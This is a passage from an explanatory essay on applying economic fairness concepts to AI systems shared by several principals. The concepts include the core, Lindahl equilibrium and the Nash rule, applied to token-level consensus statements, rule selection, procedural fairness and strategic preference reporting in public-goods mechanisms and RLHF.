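The Lindahl mix for the health AI is also lopsided, since principal 3 gets the whole gain from sharing one mix. A mix with about 31% Cautious replies, halfway along the core, would give principals 1 and 2 a utility of 0.72 and principal 3 a utility of 0.42. Each would get half of the improvement available to it within the core. A developer who wants all three principals to benefit from sharing the AI has a reason to prefer this mix, although the Nash rule doesn't support choosing the midpoint.

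### People who do better with voluntary contributions

The Lindahl outcome can also leave poorer people worse off than a voluntary fund would. Buchholz and colleagues give an example with two countries whose utility is the money they keep times the amount of the public good. Suppose their incomes are 60 and 40. With voluntary contributions, the richer country gives 26.7 and the poorer one gives 6.7, so each keeps 33.3 and they have the same utility. At the Lindahl outcome, each contributes half of its income, and the poorer country's utility falls from about 1,111 to 1,000.

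| | Public good | Utility of the richer country | Utility of the poorer country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contributions | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| Lindahl | 50 | 1,500 | 1,000 |

The poorer country loses because its share of the cost doubles from 20% to 40%, which outweighs the benefit of having more of the public good. In this example, both countries gain only if each has between 4/9 and 5/9 of the total income. More generally, a country that contributes voluntarily gains if its Lindahl share of the cost is no higher than its voluntary share.

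Preferences matter as well as income. A country that cares more about the public good than the other tends to bear too much of the cost under voluntary contributions, even if its income is moderate. In another of their examples, when the country that cares more has about 38% of the income, each country's cost share is the same under voluntary contributions as in the Lindahl outcome, so both gain from moving to the Lindahl outcome.

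Larger groups also make losses less likely, because voluntary giving falls further short of what the group needs. With two countries of each kind, voluntary contributions produce 40 units of the public good and Lindahl prices produce 100, which raises the poorer countries' utility from 1,600 to 2,000. With three or more copies of each country, every country in this example gains, whatever the original distribution of income. But this result concerns copies of a given set of countries. Buchholz and colleagues also show that, under a mild condition on preferences, for any number of countries there is some income distribution at which only one country gains.

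A similar loss can occur with a shared AI, even though influence budgets have no other use. Suppose two principals with equal budgets share a translation AI. Principal 1 gets a utility of 1 if all translations are formal and 0 if all are informal. Principal 2 gets 0.9 if all are formal and 1 if all are informal. If each directs half of the replies, the AI gives half of each kind, and their utilities are 0.5 and 0.95. In the Lindahl outcome, all translations are formal, and their utilities are 1 and 0.9. Principal 2 loses 0.05 because it was already benefiting from the formal translations that principal 1's budget funded, and at Lindahl prices it must fund half of the formal translations itself. It still has no objection, because it could get only 0.5 from its own budget.

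## Applying the core to what a language model says

Every calculation so far has started from a short list of behaviors, such as the health AI's three kinds of reply, and we knew how much each principal valued them. But a language model can write any text, so a developer can't list all its replies in advance or ask people to rate each one. Blair and Larson (2025) apply the core to the text itself in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*.

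Blair and Larson aim to write a consensus statement for people who have each written an opinion on some issue. The Habermas Machine, an earlier system for this, has a language model draft several statements and then applies a voting procedure to them. Another method asks a model to write the statement that best meets some fairness goal and assumes that it succeeds. Blair and Larson object that in both cases nobody can see how the model balanced the opinions as it wrote, so it could favor some without anyone noticing.

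### Statements as paths through a tree

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token a probability of coming next, and a program picks one. All possible statements therefore form a tree. The root is an empty text, each branch adds a token, and a special closing token ends the statement. To keep the tree finite, Blair and Larson set a maximum length and follow only the few next tokens to which a base model gives the highest probabilities.

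One approach represents each person with her own language model. A developer could train this model on her preferences or prompt an ordinary model with her written opinion. Her utility for a statement is the probability that her model would write exactly that statement, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a statement has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, her utility is 0.2.

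Here the behaviors are complete statements, and the mix is a lottery over them. Each of n people has an influence budget of 1/n, which she can think of as her share of the probability. Each person's expected utility is linear in the statements' probabilities and none of them is capped, so the lottery that the Nash rule selects is in the core.

In the health example, suppose someone asks whether a rash is serious. The Cautious reply is "Ask a doctor", the Frank reply is "Probably not", and the Balanced reply is "Probably not, but watch for fever". Principal 1 values Cautious at 1 and Balanced at 0.6. A model that writes Cautious with probability 0.625 and Balanced with probability 0.375 represents the same preferences, because only the ratio between the two numbers matters. So the Nash lottery is still 1/6 Cautious and 5/6 Balanced.

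Blair and Larson then turn the lottery into a rule for choosing one token at a time. The probability of a token is the total lottery probability of the statements that continue with it, divided by the total for all statements that are still possible. At the start, "Ask" has probability 1/6 and "Probably" has 5/6. Ending the reply after "Probably not" would produce Frank, which has lottery probability 0, so the closing token has probability 0 ÷ 5/6 = 0. The comma has probability 5/6 ÷ 5/6 = 1, so the AI always adds the warning.

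If we multiply the probabilities along a path, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, leaving only the lottery probability of the complete statement. Blair and Larson prove this by induction for any tree. Writing token by token therefore produces the same lottery as the Nash rule, so the result is still in the core.

The rule has to plan over complete statements. If the AI instead averaged the three principals' models at each token, it would give about 42% Cautious, 46% Balanced and 12% Frank replies. That mix includes both Cautious and Frank replies, so all three principals would object to it.

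### Testing for objections

Blair and Larson checked the result on a small artificial tree with three branches at each step and a depth of four, which gives 81 complete statements. They gave each simulated person and each token a random direction, and each person's model assigns higher probability to tokens whose directions are closer to hers. A polarization setting controls the strength of this effect. At zero, every model assigns all tokens equal probability. If a person's model makes one token twice as likely as another at some setting, the ratio is 4 to 1 at double that setting and 8 to 1 at triple.

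For each coalition, a program finds the largest factor by which the coalition could multiply the utility of all its members at once, using only its own share of the probability. A factor above 1 means that it has an objection that makes every member better off. We can run the same test on the health example:

| Mix | Largest factor | Coalition that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Nash rule (1/6 Cautious, 5/6 Balanced) | 1 | No coalition can gain |
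| Uniform (1/3 of each) | 1.25 | Principals 1 and 2 |
| Highest total utility (Cautious only) | No limit | Principal 3, who now gets 0 |

In the artificial tree, the Nash rule's policy stayed at a factor of 1 at every level of polarization. The uniform policy, which picks each of the 81 statements equally often, became steadily easier to block as polarization rose. The utilitarian policy, which always picks the statement with the highest total utility, became very easy to block.

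The first of these results follows from the theorem, so the test mainly confirms that the program works. The other two are more useful. At zero polarization nobody can object to anything, because every statement is worth 1/81 to everyone. A rule that ignores coalitions may therefore look harmless when people mostly agree but treat some of them badly when they don't.

### What coarser blocks can lose

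If the AI considers 10 tokens at each of 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ possible statements, far too many to list. Blair and Larson suggest grouping tokens into blocks. With ten candidates for each ten-token block, there would be five steps and 100,000 statements, which a computer can handle. The lottery is then in the core, but only relative to the statements that remain. They compare this to an election, in which we judge the result against the candidates who ran.

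They also prove that the loss from grouping has no limit. Suppose two people each have a utility of 0.9 for one statement and 0.01 for another. With both statements available, the Nash rule always picks the first, and the product of utilities is 0.81. If the blocks leave out the first statement, the lottery can only pick the second, and the product is 0.0001, which is 8,100 times smaller. We can make this ratio as large as we like by lowering the 0.01. The second outcome is still in the core, because nobody can object by proposing a statement that the tree does not contain.

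In the health example, if the blocks left out the Balanced reply, the Nash rule would choose 2/3 Cautious and 1/3 Frank. All three principals would object to that mix if they knew they could have Balanced. So whoever decides which tokens or blocks go into the tree has much of the influence that Blair and Larson wanted to take away from the model. In their method, a base model proposes the tokens. Adding more statements can't lower the Nash product, so a developer with more computing time can reduce the problem. Blair and Larson leave to future work how to find an approximate core without examining the whole tree.

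### Whether probability measures preference

All of this depends on whether a person's model gives higher probability to statements she likes better. Blair and Larson tested this with data from 42 people who had each written an opinion on abortion and rated five statements from 1 to 5. They gave each opinion to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and measured the probability the model gave each statement as a paraphrase of that opinion. They then calculated a rank correlation for each person, which shows how well the model's order of the statements agrees with hers.

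The correlation rose as they gave the model more of the person's opinion, from the last quarter of the words to all of them, but they describe it as "still somewhat low" even with the full text. A stronger model or a longer interview might raise it. For now, the guarantee protects the preferences that the model attributes to people, which may differ quite a lot from their actual preferences.

The test also averaged the logarithm of the probability over the tokens, which corrects for length, whereas the core result uses the probability of the whole statement. Under the core result's measure, if each token has a probability of 0.5, a statement of 20 tokens has a utility of about one in a million, and one of 40 tokens about one in a trillion. Adding a sentence that a person fully agrees with would therefore greatly reduce her measured utility.

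This matters most for compromises. Suppose five people each have a favorite statement that is worth nothing to the others, and each token of a compromise is 10% less likely for everyone than the matching token of her favorite. If the statements have 15 tokens, the compromise is worth 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, of a favorite. When the lottery gives each favorite a fifth of the probability, each person's Lindahl price for the compromise is 0.21. The five prices add up to 1.03, which is more than 1, so the compromise enters the lottery. With 16 tokens they add up to only 0.93, so the AI would write one of the five favorites at random. Real statements are usually longer than 16 tokens, so a compromise like this would usually be left out.

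The proof doesn't require this utility. For complete statements, any score that is never negative would work. Averaging over the tokens and converting the result back into a probability would make the compromise worth 90% of a favorite at any length. Blair and Larson's correlations would then be more relevant, but they only show how well the model ranks the statements, and a lottery also depends on how much better one statement is than another.

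### Searching for one statement

A lottery is fair before the draw, but it produces only one statement. For cases where people need a single text, Blair and Larson drop the core and look for the statement that fits the worst-off person best. This can conflict with the core. In the health example, it would always choose Balanced, and principals 1 and 2 would have an objection.

It also requires comparisons between people, which the core avoids. If one person's model assigns low probability to almost any text, perhaps because she wrote in an unusual style, she will look like the worst-off person whatever the statement contains.

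Blair and Larson search the tree in two ways. *Finite lookahead* tries every continuation of a few tokens, adds the first token of the one that is best for the worst-off person, and repeats. *Beam search* keeps only the few most promising partial texts at each step. After either search, the language model edits the wording. This kind of search works only if a person's model responds to the right words, which Blair and Larson checked on a few sentences. When the prompt specified morning, for example, the largest change came at the word that was either "spaghetti" or "pancakes".

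They score a statement by its *perplexity* for the worst-off person, where lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means that her model gave the tokens a probability of 1/4 on average (a geometric mean). On three issues from the Habermas Machine's data, with Llama both writing and scoring the statements, the averages were:

| Method | Perplexity for the worst-off person |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
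| Finite lookahead | 4.18 |
| Best of 4 drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine, run with Llama | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statement | 15.69 |

Blair and Larson give a possible reason for the last score, which is that a different language model wrote the original Habermas Machine statements. In a harder test on five issues in their appendix, Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, wrote the statements, and both Gemma and Llama scored them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also ranked the six methods on behalf of each person. The last column gives the worst rank each method received in a trial, averaged over the trials.

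| Method | Scored by Gemma | Scored by Llama | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Habermas Machine, 5 candidates | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Beam search beat the best of 5 drafts when Gemma scored its own drafts, but clearly lost when Llama did the scoring. Some of its advantage in the first test therefore probably came from fitting the scoring model. Writing 50 drafts and keeping the best one did better than either search on all three measures, although it takes more drafts. Blair and Larson have no theoretical guarantee for the single statement. They recommend using their method's output as material for discussion, not as a binding decision.

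### When the AI must act in one way

For an AI that answers many questions, a lottery and a mix have nearly the same result. If each health reply is Cautious with probability 1/6, about a sixth of the health replies will be Cautious. Some choices don't repeat in this way, such as whether the AI should have a rule about reporting crimes.

If there is only one such choice, the core barely constrains it. A coalition with a third of the influence can't put a third of a rule in place, so only all the principals together can propose an alternative. In the health example, a policy of always giving Cautious replies would be in the core, and so would always giving Balanced ones or always giving Frank ones, since no change would suit everybody.

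The core is more demanding when the developer must choose several whole items, such as ten rules for a model to follow. A tenth of the principals can then pay for one rule. But with indivisible items the core can be empty. Suppose six people with equal budgets choose three rules out of six. The first three people care only about rules A, B and C, and rank them like this:

- Person 1: A, then B, then C
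- Person 2: B, then C, then A
- Person 3: C, then A, then B

The other three people have the same kind of disagreement about rules D, E and F. The list has only three places, so one of the two groups gets at most one rule. If the first group gets only A, persons 2 and 3 have an objection, because both prefer C and their two budgets of 1/6 together cover exactly one of the three rules. The same happens with B or C, so any list fails. A mix could avoid this by including a part of each rule.

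Economists and computer scientists have responded by looking for *approximate cores*, which disregard weaker objections. One approach counts an objection only if it would multiply every member's utility by some factor. As Kroer and Peters recount, Kamesh Munagala and colleagues proved in 2022 that rounding a Lindahl equilibrium to whole items achieves a factor of 9.27. They could not efficiently compute the equilibrium, and the best factor they could achieve efficiently without it was 67.37. Kroer and Peters's program computes the equilibrium efficiently when utilities are linear with caps.

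Even a factor of 9.27 is a weak guarantee, because a coalition that could make all its members nine times better off would not count as having an objection.

### Lindahl equilibrium from rankings

The other approach leaves utilities unchanged and requires a larger coalition to block an outcome. *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* (Song and Nguyen, 2026) needs only each person's ranking of the possible outcomes. Rankings suit language models better than utilities do, since Blair and Larson's correlations concern only the order of the statements.

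When people only rank outcomes and must buy them whole, a small change in price can make a person switch from one outcome to another, and the usual proof that an equilibrium exists fails. Song and Nguyen solve this by giving people random incomes. Suppose someone prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, her prices for them are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/3, and her income is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. She buys *a* with probability 1/2, *b* with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/3. If the price of *a* rises slightly, the probability that she buys it falls slightly.

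In Song and Nguyen's equilibrium, people may demand different allocations. The common allocation must contain at least as much of each outcome as any person buys, and it may contain more than a person buys only if her price for that outcome is zero. Song and Nguyen prove that this equilibrium always exists, and then round it to a lottery over whole outcomes.

After each draw, the method counts some people as represented. A coalition of represented people can object only if it has more than a set multiple of the budget that its plan would normally require. Each person's chance of being represented is at least 1 − e^−α, where α is one less than the multiple. This guarantees a chance of at least 63% when the multiple is 2 and at least 95% when it is 4.

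For a single outcome that covers everyone, Song and Nguyen prove a multiple of 6.24, compared with 32 for the best earlier result on general preferences. They report that Gao and colleagues reached 3.65 in 2025 for the case where people only approve or disapprove of each item. We can't compare these numbers with 9.27, because 9.27 is a factor on utility.

With ten rules, the exact core lets 10% of the principals insist on one rule. At a multiple of 6.24, it would take more than 62% of them, so a minority of a third would have no guarantee. No group could insist on two rules, because that would take 125% of the principals. Other research shows that no method can guarantee a multiple below 2 for everyone, so the multiple could be lowered to 2 at best.

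The results also assume that any two outcomes can merge into one that everybody likes at least as much as either, at no more than their combined cost. As in Foley's theorem, this means that additions can't make anyone worse off. The assumption is reasonable for lists of projects, where people can ignore the ones they don't use. Song and Nguyen suggest that it also applies to statements, with the number of tokens as the cost. But someone who wants a frank answer may like it less with a page of warnings attached, and a statement that combines two opposite opinions may please nobody.

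### Weighting popular items

*Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* starts from the Nash rule's failure under caps. In the earlier example, if we count each unit of project A as only half a unit of utility, the Nash rule no longer gives too much to D. It gives 3 units to A, half a unit each to B and C, and 2 to D, which is the Lindahl outcome. The paper proves that, under a mild condition, weights like this always exist when people approve or disapprove of each item. It also proves that the resulting outcome is in the core and solves Kroer and Peters's program.

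The paper then uses these mixes to find lists of whole rules. Suppose a mix in the core gives a person 2.7 rules' worth of what she approves of. If a list gives her at least two rules she approves of, and gives everyone else at least their own number rounded down, the list is in the core too. A coalition that objected to the list would have to give each member at least one more approved rule than the list does. For her, that means at least 3, which is more than the 2.7 she gets from the mix. The same holds for the other members, so the coalition would also have an objection to the mix, which is impossible because the mix is in the core.

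Such a list doesn't always follow directly from the mix, but the paper gives a computer-assisted proof that a list in the core exists for any election with at most eight equally weighted voters. Whether one always exists with more voters is still an open question.

An AI has far more than eight users, but they may fall into a few groups. The paper cites a result by Becker and colleagues (2026) that covers up to seven types of voter, each with any weight. So if a developer sorts users into at most seven groups, and everyone in a group approves of the same rules, there is a list of rules to which no coalition objects. The result for eight voters doesn't extend to eight groups of unequal size. The paper also suggests that its weights could certify that a list is in the core. Checking this directly can take a very long time, but a computer can quickly check whether suitable weights support the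 list.

### A weaker core for federated learning

In *federated learning*, several organizations train one model together while each keeps its own data. Kroer and Peters note that Chaudhury and colleagues applied the core to this setting in 2022 and proved that the Nash rule always satisfies it, even when utility is not linear. This result seems to contradict the failures of the Nash rule described earlier.

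In Foley's definition, a coalition with half of the influence gets half of the total to spend. Chaudhury and colleagues instead let it plan with the whole total, but then halve its members' utilities. If utility is linear and there are no caps, the two definitions are equivalent, which is why Blair and Larson can use either one for lotteries.

Otherwise the second definition usually allows fewer objections. In Fain and colleagues' square-root example, the Nash rule gives the second group a utility of 0.58. The group has an objection under the first definition, because it could get 0.71 by spending its own half of the total. It has no objection under the second definition, because the comparison is with half the utility it would get from the whole total, which is half of √1, or 0.5.

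The example with projects A to D works out the same way. Persons 1 and 2 get 3 each under the Nash rule and could get 3.5 each on their own. If they planned with all 6 units, they could get 4.5 each, but two-thirds of that is 3, which they already get. A developer who reads that a training method is "in the core" should check which core is meant, because the weaker one can leave a group with less than it could get with its own budget.

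### A core for having a say

*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) changes what people are assumed to want. It studies a *bandit* problem, in which a system repeatedly picks one of several actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Each action gives a reward to each person. People are assumed to want a larger *decision share*, which is the probability that the system picks one of their favorite actions. A policy is in the *procedural core* if no coalition could use its share of the probability to raise one member's decision share without lowering another member's.

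They argue that people care about having a say as well as about results. Suppose two children both like the front seat of a car best, then the back right, then the back left. If one child always sits in the back right while the other alternates between the front and the back left, both may do about equally well on average, but only one ever gets the front seat.

The usual Nash rule, which maximizes the product of utilities, can violate the procedural core. In an example from Caiata and colleagues, person 1 values two actions at 1 and 0.99, and person 2 values them at 0 and 1. The Nash rule always picks the second action, which gives person 1 a utility of 0.99 but a decision share of 0. Person 1 could get a decision share of 1/2 by directing half of the choices, and so has an objection. They prove that maximizing the product of decision shares instead always gives an outcome in the procedural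 core.

For the health AI, the new rule gives 2/3 Cautious and 1/3 Frank replies. This is the only mix in the procedural core, but it is the simple division, to which all three principals object in the ordinary sense. The Lindahl mix is in the ordinary core but not the procedural core. It never includes Frank, Principal 3's favorite, so Principal 3's decision share is 0. No mix is in both cores, so the developer has to decide whether influence means getting good results or getting one's first choice some of the time.

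Caiata and colleagues accept this inefficiency as a result of valuing equal voice for its own sake, not as a defect. In 7,776 artificial cases, they found that policies with equal voice gave up little total utility or equality, while policies that aimed at results gave up more equal voice. The health example is less favorable, with a total utility of 1.67 under the new rule, compared with 1.83 for the Lindahl mix and a maximum of 2.

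Under the procedural core, small differences in value also count as much as large ones. Person 1 would lose only 0.01 from never getting the first action, but this counts the same as losing everything. If person 1 valued the second action at 1.01 instead of 0.99, the same policy would give person 1 a decision share of 1. Such cases will be hard for a system that has to learn people's favorites by trial and error, because it must distinguish 1 from 0.99 to know whom the policy leaves out.

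## Whether people would report their preferences truthfully

Learning people's preferences is harder if they have a reason to mislead the system. The Lindahl mixes in earlier sections use the principals' true values, but a developer knows only the values they report. A principal who knows how the mix depends on the reports can choose what to report to get a mix they like better.

### Understating a value to save money

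Samuelson objected to Lindahl's idea in 1954, in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*, on the grounds that people would have reason to misreport their preferences. A Lindahl price is the value a person places on one more unit, and only she knows that value. If she understates it, her price falls, but the amount of the public good falls much less because it depends on everybody's reports. Groves and Ledyard (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, quote Samuelson's remark that one person can "hope to snatch some selfish benefit" in a way that the pricing of private goods prevents. For example, a shopper who pretends not to want bread goes without it.

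Groves and Ledyard model this as a "Lindahl government". Each person reports, for every possible amount of the public good, what one more unit would be worth to her. The government buys the amount at which these reported values add up to the cost of one more unit. It then charges each person the same price for every unit, equal to the value she reported for the last one.

On the lake, Amy would want 30 tanks of spray if it were free. Suppose she claims she would want only 20. At x tanks, the five reported values of one more tank then add up to 110 − 5x, which equals the $40 cost of a tank when x is 14. The lake gets 14 tanks instead of 16, and the two lost tanks were worth $30 to Amy. But her price drops from $14 to $6 a tank, which cuts her bill from $224 to $84, so she gains $238 a week instead of $128. If her price can't be negative, her best claim is 12.5 tanks. She then pays nothing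 and gains $297, as much as if she had left the agreement.

Her neighbors can do the same. Suppose each homeowner may misstate only the number of tanks she would want for free, and picks the number that is best for her given the others' claims. They end up buying 3.2 tanks instead of 16. At that point, if a homeowner lowered her claim by one more tank, the group would buy a fifth of a tank less, and she would lose $2.56 in benefit. She would save 80 cents on each of the 3.2 tanks, which is also $2.56, so she would gain nothing. The group's total gain falls from $640 to $230 a week. Groves and Ledyard show that false reports generally lead a Lindahl government to buy too little.

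### Letting others pay for a compromise

A principal can use its influence budget only to influence the AI's behavior, so it saves nothing by understating how much it values a behavior. But if others will keep putting their budgets toward a compromise, the principal can shift its own budget to its favorite behavior.

In the health example, suppose principal 1 reports that Balanced is worth 0.25 to it, when the true value is 0.6. The other two report truthfully. If c is the share of Cautious replies and the rest are Balanced, the reported utilities are 0.25 + 0.75c, 0.6 + 0.4c and 0.6(1 − c). Their product is largest when

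0.75/(0.25 + 0.75c) + 0.4/(0.6 + 0.4c) = 1/(1 − c)

At c = 4/9, the left side is 9/7 + 18/35 = 9/5, and so is the right side. The share of Cautious replies therefore rises from 1/6 to 4/9. The Lindahl prices confirm that this is an equilibrium for the reported values:

| | Price of Cautious | Price of Balanced | Price of Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 0 |
| Principal 2 | 3/7 | 9/35 | 0 |
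| Principal 3 | 0 | 3/5 | 1 |
| Sum of prices | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Principal 1's price for Balanced has fallen from 0.3 to about 0.14, and principal 3's has risen from 0.4 to 0.6. Measured by their true values, the utility of principals 1 and 2 rises from 2/3 each to 0.6 + 0.4 × 4/9 = 7/9, while principal 3's falls from 1/2 to 0.6 × 5/9 = 1/3. Principal 2 gains as much as principal 1 even though principal 2 reported truthfully.

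The new mix is at the other end of the true core, so no coalition would have an objection to it even if the lie were discovered. The core therefore doesn't protect principal 3 from that mix.

Principal 3 still keeps the 1/3 it could get alone, because that guarantee depends only on its own report. This limits what principal 1 can gain, since no mix that gives principal 3 at least 1/3 can give principal 1 more than 7/9. Principal 3 cannot gain by lying while the others are truthful, because principals 1 and 2 can together secure 2/3 each without principal 3, and any mix that gives them that much leaves principal 3 with at most the 1/2 it already has.

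Principal 1 can also exaggerate too much:

| Reported value of Balanced | Cautious | Balanced | Frank | True utility of principals 1 and 2 | True utility of principal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Principal 1 reports 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Principal 1 reports 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Principal 1 reports 0.2 or less | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
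| Principals 1 and 2 both report 0.25 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

In the last two rows, principal 3 would have to pay so much for Balanced that it prefers to spend its budget on Frank, so the compromise disappears and principals 1 and 2 gain nothing from the lie. To lie well, principal 1 needs to know the others' values and whether principal 2 is lying too.

Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020) explain in *Funding Public Projects* why the Nash rule rewards such reports. The product of utilities falls sharply when somebody's utility is very low, so when a person pretends to dislike a popular project, her utility appears low and the rule moves money toward her other projects. They compare a similar case to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two people have one unit of money each, and each values her own favorite project at 1.5 and a shared compromise at 1. Whatever the other does, each gets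 0.5 more by funding her favorite. If both do so, each has a utility of 1.5, but each would have 2 if both funded the compromise.

Using a different rule would not solve the problem. Brandl and colleagues cite Hylland's 1980 theorem that every efficient rule of this kind rewards some false reports, unless one person dictates the outcome. Similar results hold even if people only approve or disapprove of each project. Brandl and colleagues prioritize efficiency and do not analyze false reports.

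### Groves and Ledyard's tax

When people can pay money, a tax can remove the reason to understate. In Groves and Ledyard's mechanism, each person i sends the government a number mᵢ, which is how many units she wants to add to what the others have asked for. It may be negative. The government buys the total, y, and charges her

Tᵢ = αᵢqy + (γ/2) × [((n − 1)/n) × (mᵢ − μᵢ)² − σᵢ²]

Here q is the cost of a unit, n is the number of people, and αᵢ is person i's fixed share of the cost. μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of the other people's numbers, and γ is a positive constant that the government chooses. She pays her share of the cost and a penalty that grows as her number moves away from the others' average, minus a rebate she can't influence.

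Asking for one more unit costs her αᵢq + γ × ((n − 1)/n) × (mᵢ − μᵢ). She adjusts her number until this equals what the unit is worth to her. When we add these costs over everyone, the penalty terms cancel because the differences mᵢ − μᵢ sum to zero. The shares αᵢ sum to 1, so everyone's values for one more unit add up to q, which is Samuelson's condition.

On the lake, with equal shares of $8 a tank and γ = 1, the result is:

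| | Number she sends | Tax | Lindahl payment | Value of 16 tanks to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 9.2 | $143.00 | $224 | $352 |
| Bev | 6.2 | $120.50 | $176 | $304 |
| Cat | 3.2 | $113.00 | $128 | $256 |
| Dee | 0.2 | $120.50 | $80 | $208 |
| Eve | −2.8 | $143.00 | $32 | $160 |

The numbers add up to 16 tanks and the taxes to $640, which equals the cost. One more tank would add $14 to Amy's tax and $2 to Eve's, the same as their Lindahl prices, so neither gains by asking for less. Every equilibrium of the mechanism is efficient, and the budget balances if there are at least three people. Each person needs to know only the mean and variance of the others' numbers.

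However, the total payments are not Lindahl payments. Eve pays as much as Amy because her number is equally far from the others' average. If the government set γ at 1/4, Eve would owe $188 for spray worth $160 to her. She would do better with no agreement, so she would have an objection by herself, and the outcome would be efficient but outside the core.

The tax can exceed what a person owns. Groves and Ledyard describe an extreme case in which everybody but one person is identical and wants to spend nearly everything on public goods, and the tax may bankrupt that one person. Ledyard and Groves (1980), in *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods*, rule this out by also assuming that private consumption stays above some positive level in every efficient outcome.

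The mechanism also makes truth-telling a best reply only when the others are sending their equilibrium numbers, so people still have to find the equilibrium. *Partial Equilibrium Approach to the Free Rider Problem* treats this as a tradeoff for avoiding the surpluses and deficits of earlier mechanisms. Groves and Ledyard don't suggest using their rules directly, but they report that the economist Vernon Smith tried a simpler version with small groups, and that the groups quickly reached the efficient amount.

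### Hurwicz's limits

A stronger requirement is that telling the truth should be each person's best choice whatever the others do. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves each found taxes that achieve this, at least when an extra dollar is always worth the same. In Clarke's version, each homeowner on the lake would pay $8 a tank plus the loss that her report causes the others. Without Amy's report, the other four would choose 14.5 tanks. Her report raises the amount to 16 tanks, which leaves them $4.50 worse off in total, so she pays an extra $4.50. The five homeowners' extra payments total $11.25 a week.

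The shares of $8 a tank already cover the $640 cost of the spray, so the $11.25 is a surplus, and returning it could give people a new reason to lie. Leonid Hurwicz proved that no mechanism can always choose an efficient outcome, always balance its budget and make truth the best report whatever others do. He had earlier proved, for economies with only private goods, that no mechanism can always reach an efficient outcome, never leave anyone worse off than before and make honest reporting in everyone's interest in every case. Ledyard and John Roberts extended the earlier theorem to public goods.

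Groves and Ledyard's mechanism is consistent with these results because it assumes that people treat others' numbers as fixed. Someone who foresees how others will respond to her number may still gain by misleading them. *Nash and dominant strategy implementation* (Laffont and Maskin, 1982) describes the same division in later work. The results are mostly negative when telling the truth must be the best choice whatever others do, and more encouraging when it only has to be a best reply in equilibrium. According to the University of Arizona note, economists have since designed rules whose equilibria are Lindahl outcomes.

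All these taxes require money. Companies that pool money for safety testing could use such a tax, but a developer can't tax principals who have only influence budgets. A fine paid in influence would leave total influence unchanged and shift some of it to the other principals.

### Whether it pays to take part

A rule may still give people a reason to contribute even if they can gain by misreporting their preferences. Brandl and colleagues start from an Italian program that lets taxpayers direct 0.5% of their income tax to a non-profit organization. In 2017, more than 10 million people took part and directed over €300 million. Each taxpayer can name only one organization, although she might be happy to fund several, so the program misses chances to pool money for organizations that several taxpayers like. If the government instead gave all the money to the most popular organization, people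 who didn't like it would have no reason to participate.

Brandl and colleagues prove that the Nash rule, weighted by contributions, avoids both problems if people report truthfully. They show that as a person's contribution grows from zero, each added unit raises her utility by at least as much as a unit spent on the project she likes least among those she values at all.

In the health example, suppose each principal brings one unit of funding, for a total of 3 when all take part. If principal 1 stays out, the other two spend 2 units on Balanced, and principal 1 gets a utility of 1.2. If it joins, the three spend half a unit on Cautious and 2.5 units on Balanced, and its utility is 2. Joining therefore raises its utility by 0.8, which is more than the guaranteed 0.6.

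The guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because principal 1 would get 2.2 by staying out and spending its own unit on Cautious, but 2.33 by joining and reporting that Balanced is worth 0.25.

Brandl and colleagues show that no efficient rule can guarantee that joining is always at least as good as spending the money on one's favorite project. In their counterexample, three people have one unit of money each. Each has a favorite project that only she values, at 1.8 per unit spent, and all three value a compromise project at 1 per unit. An efficient rule can fund at most one favorite, because moving equal amounts from two favorites to the compromise would make everyone better off. So when all three contribute, at least one favorite, say Ann's, gets nothing. If only the other two contributed, one of their favorites would also get nothing, and the compromise would need at least 1.8 units for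 that person to do as well as she could by spending her own unit. Ann would benefit from those 1.8 units without joining, and could get another 1.8 by spending her unit on her favorite. For joining to be as good for her, the compromise would need at least 3.6 units, but the three contribute only 3 in total.

### Training a model on strategic feedback

In RLHF, developers ask people to compare answers; they rarely ask for a table of values. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when these people, called labelers, answer strategically. Each labeler's reward from an answer is a weighted sum of its features, with her own weights. She compares a fixed number of pairs of answers and is more likely to pick the answer with the higher reward. A strategic labeler compares them as if she had different weights. The developer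 wants the model with the highest average reward. A training method is *strategyproof* if no labeler can raise her expected reward by misreporting, whatever the others do.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods are not strategyproof. In one example, answer A has half a unit of each of two features, and answer B has three-quarters of a unit of the first feature only. Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature and labeler 2 only about the second. If both report truthfully, the total reward is 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so the model learns to give A. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as labeler 2 likes it, their reports on that feature cancel and the model gives B. Labeler 1's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and labeler 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

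A single strategic labeler can do far more damage than this. In the worst case, she exaggerates how much she values a feature that nobody, including her, cares about, and the resulting model can be almost arbitrarily bad.

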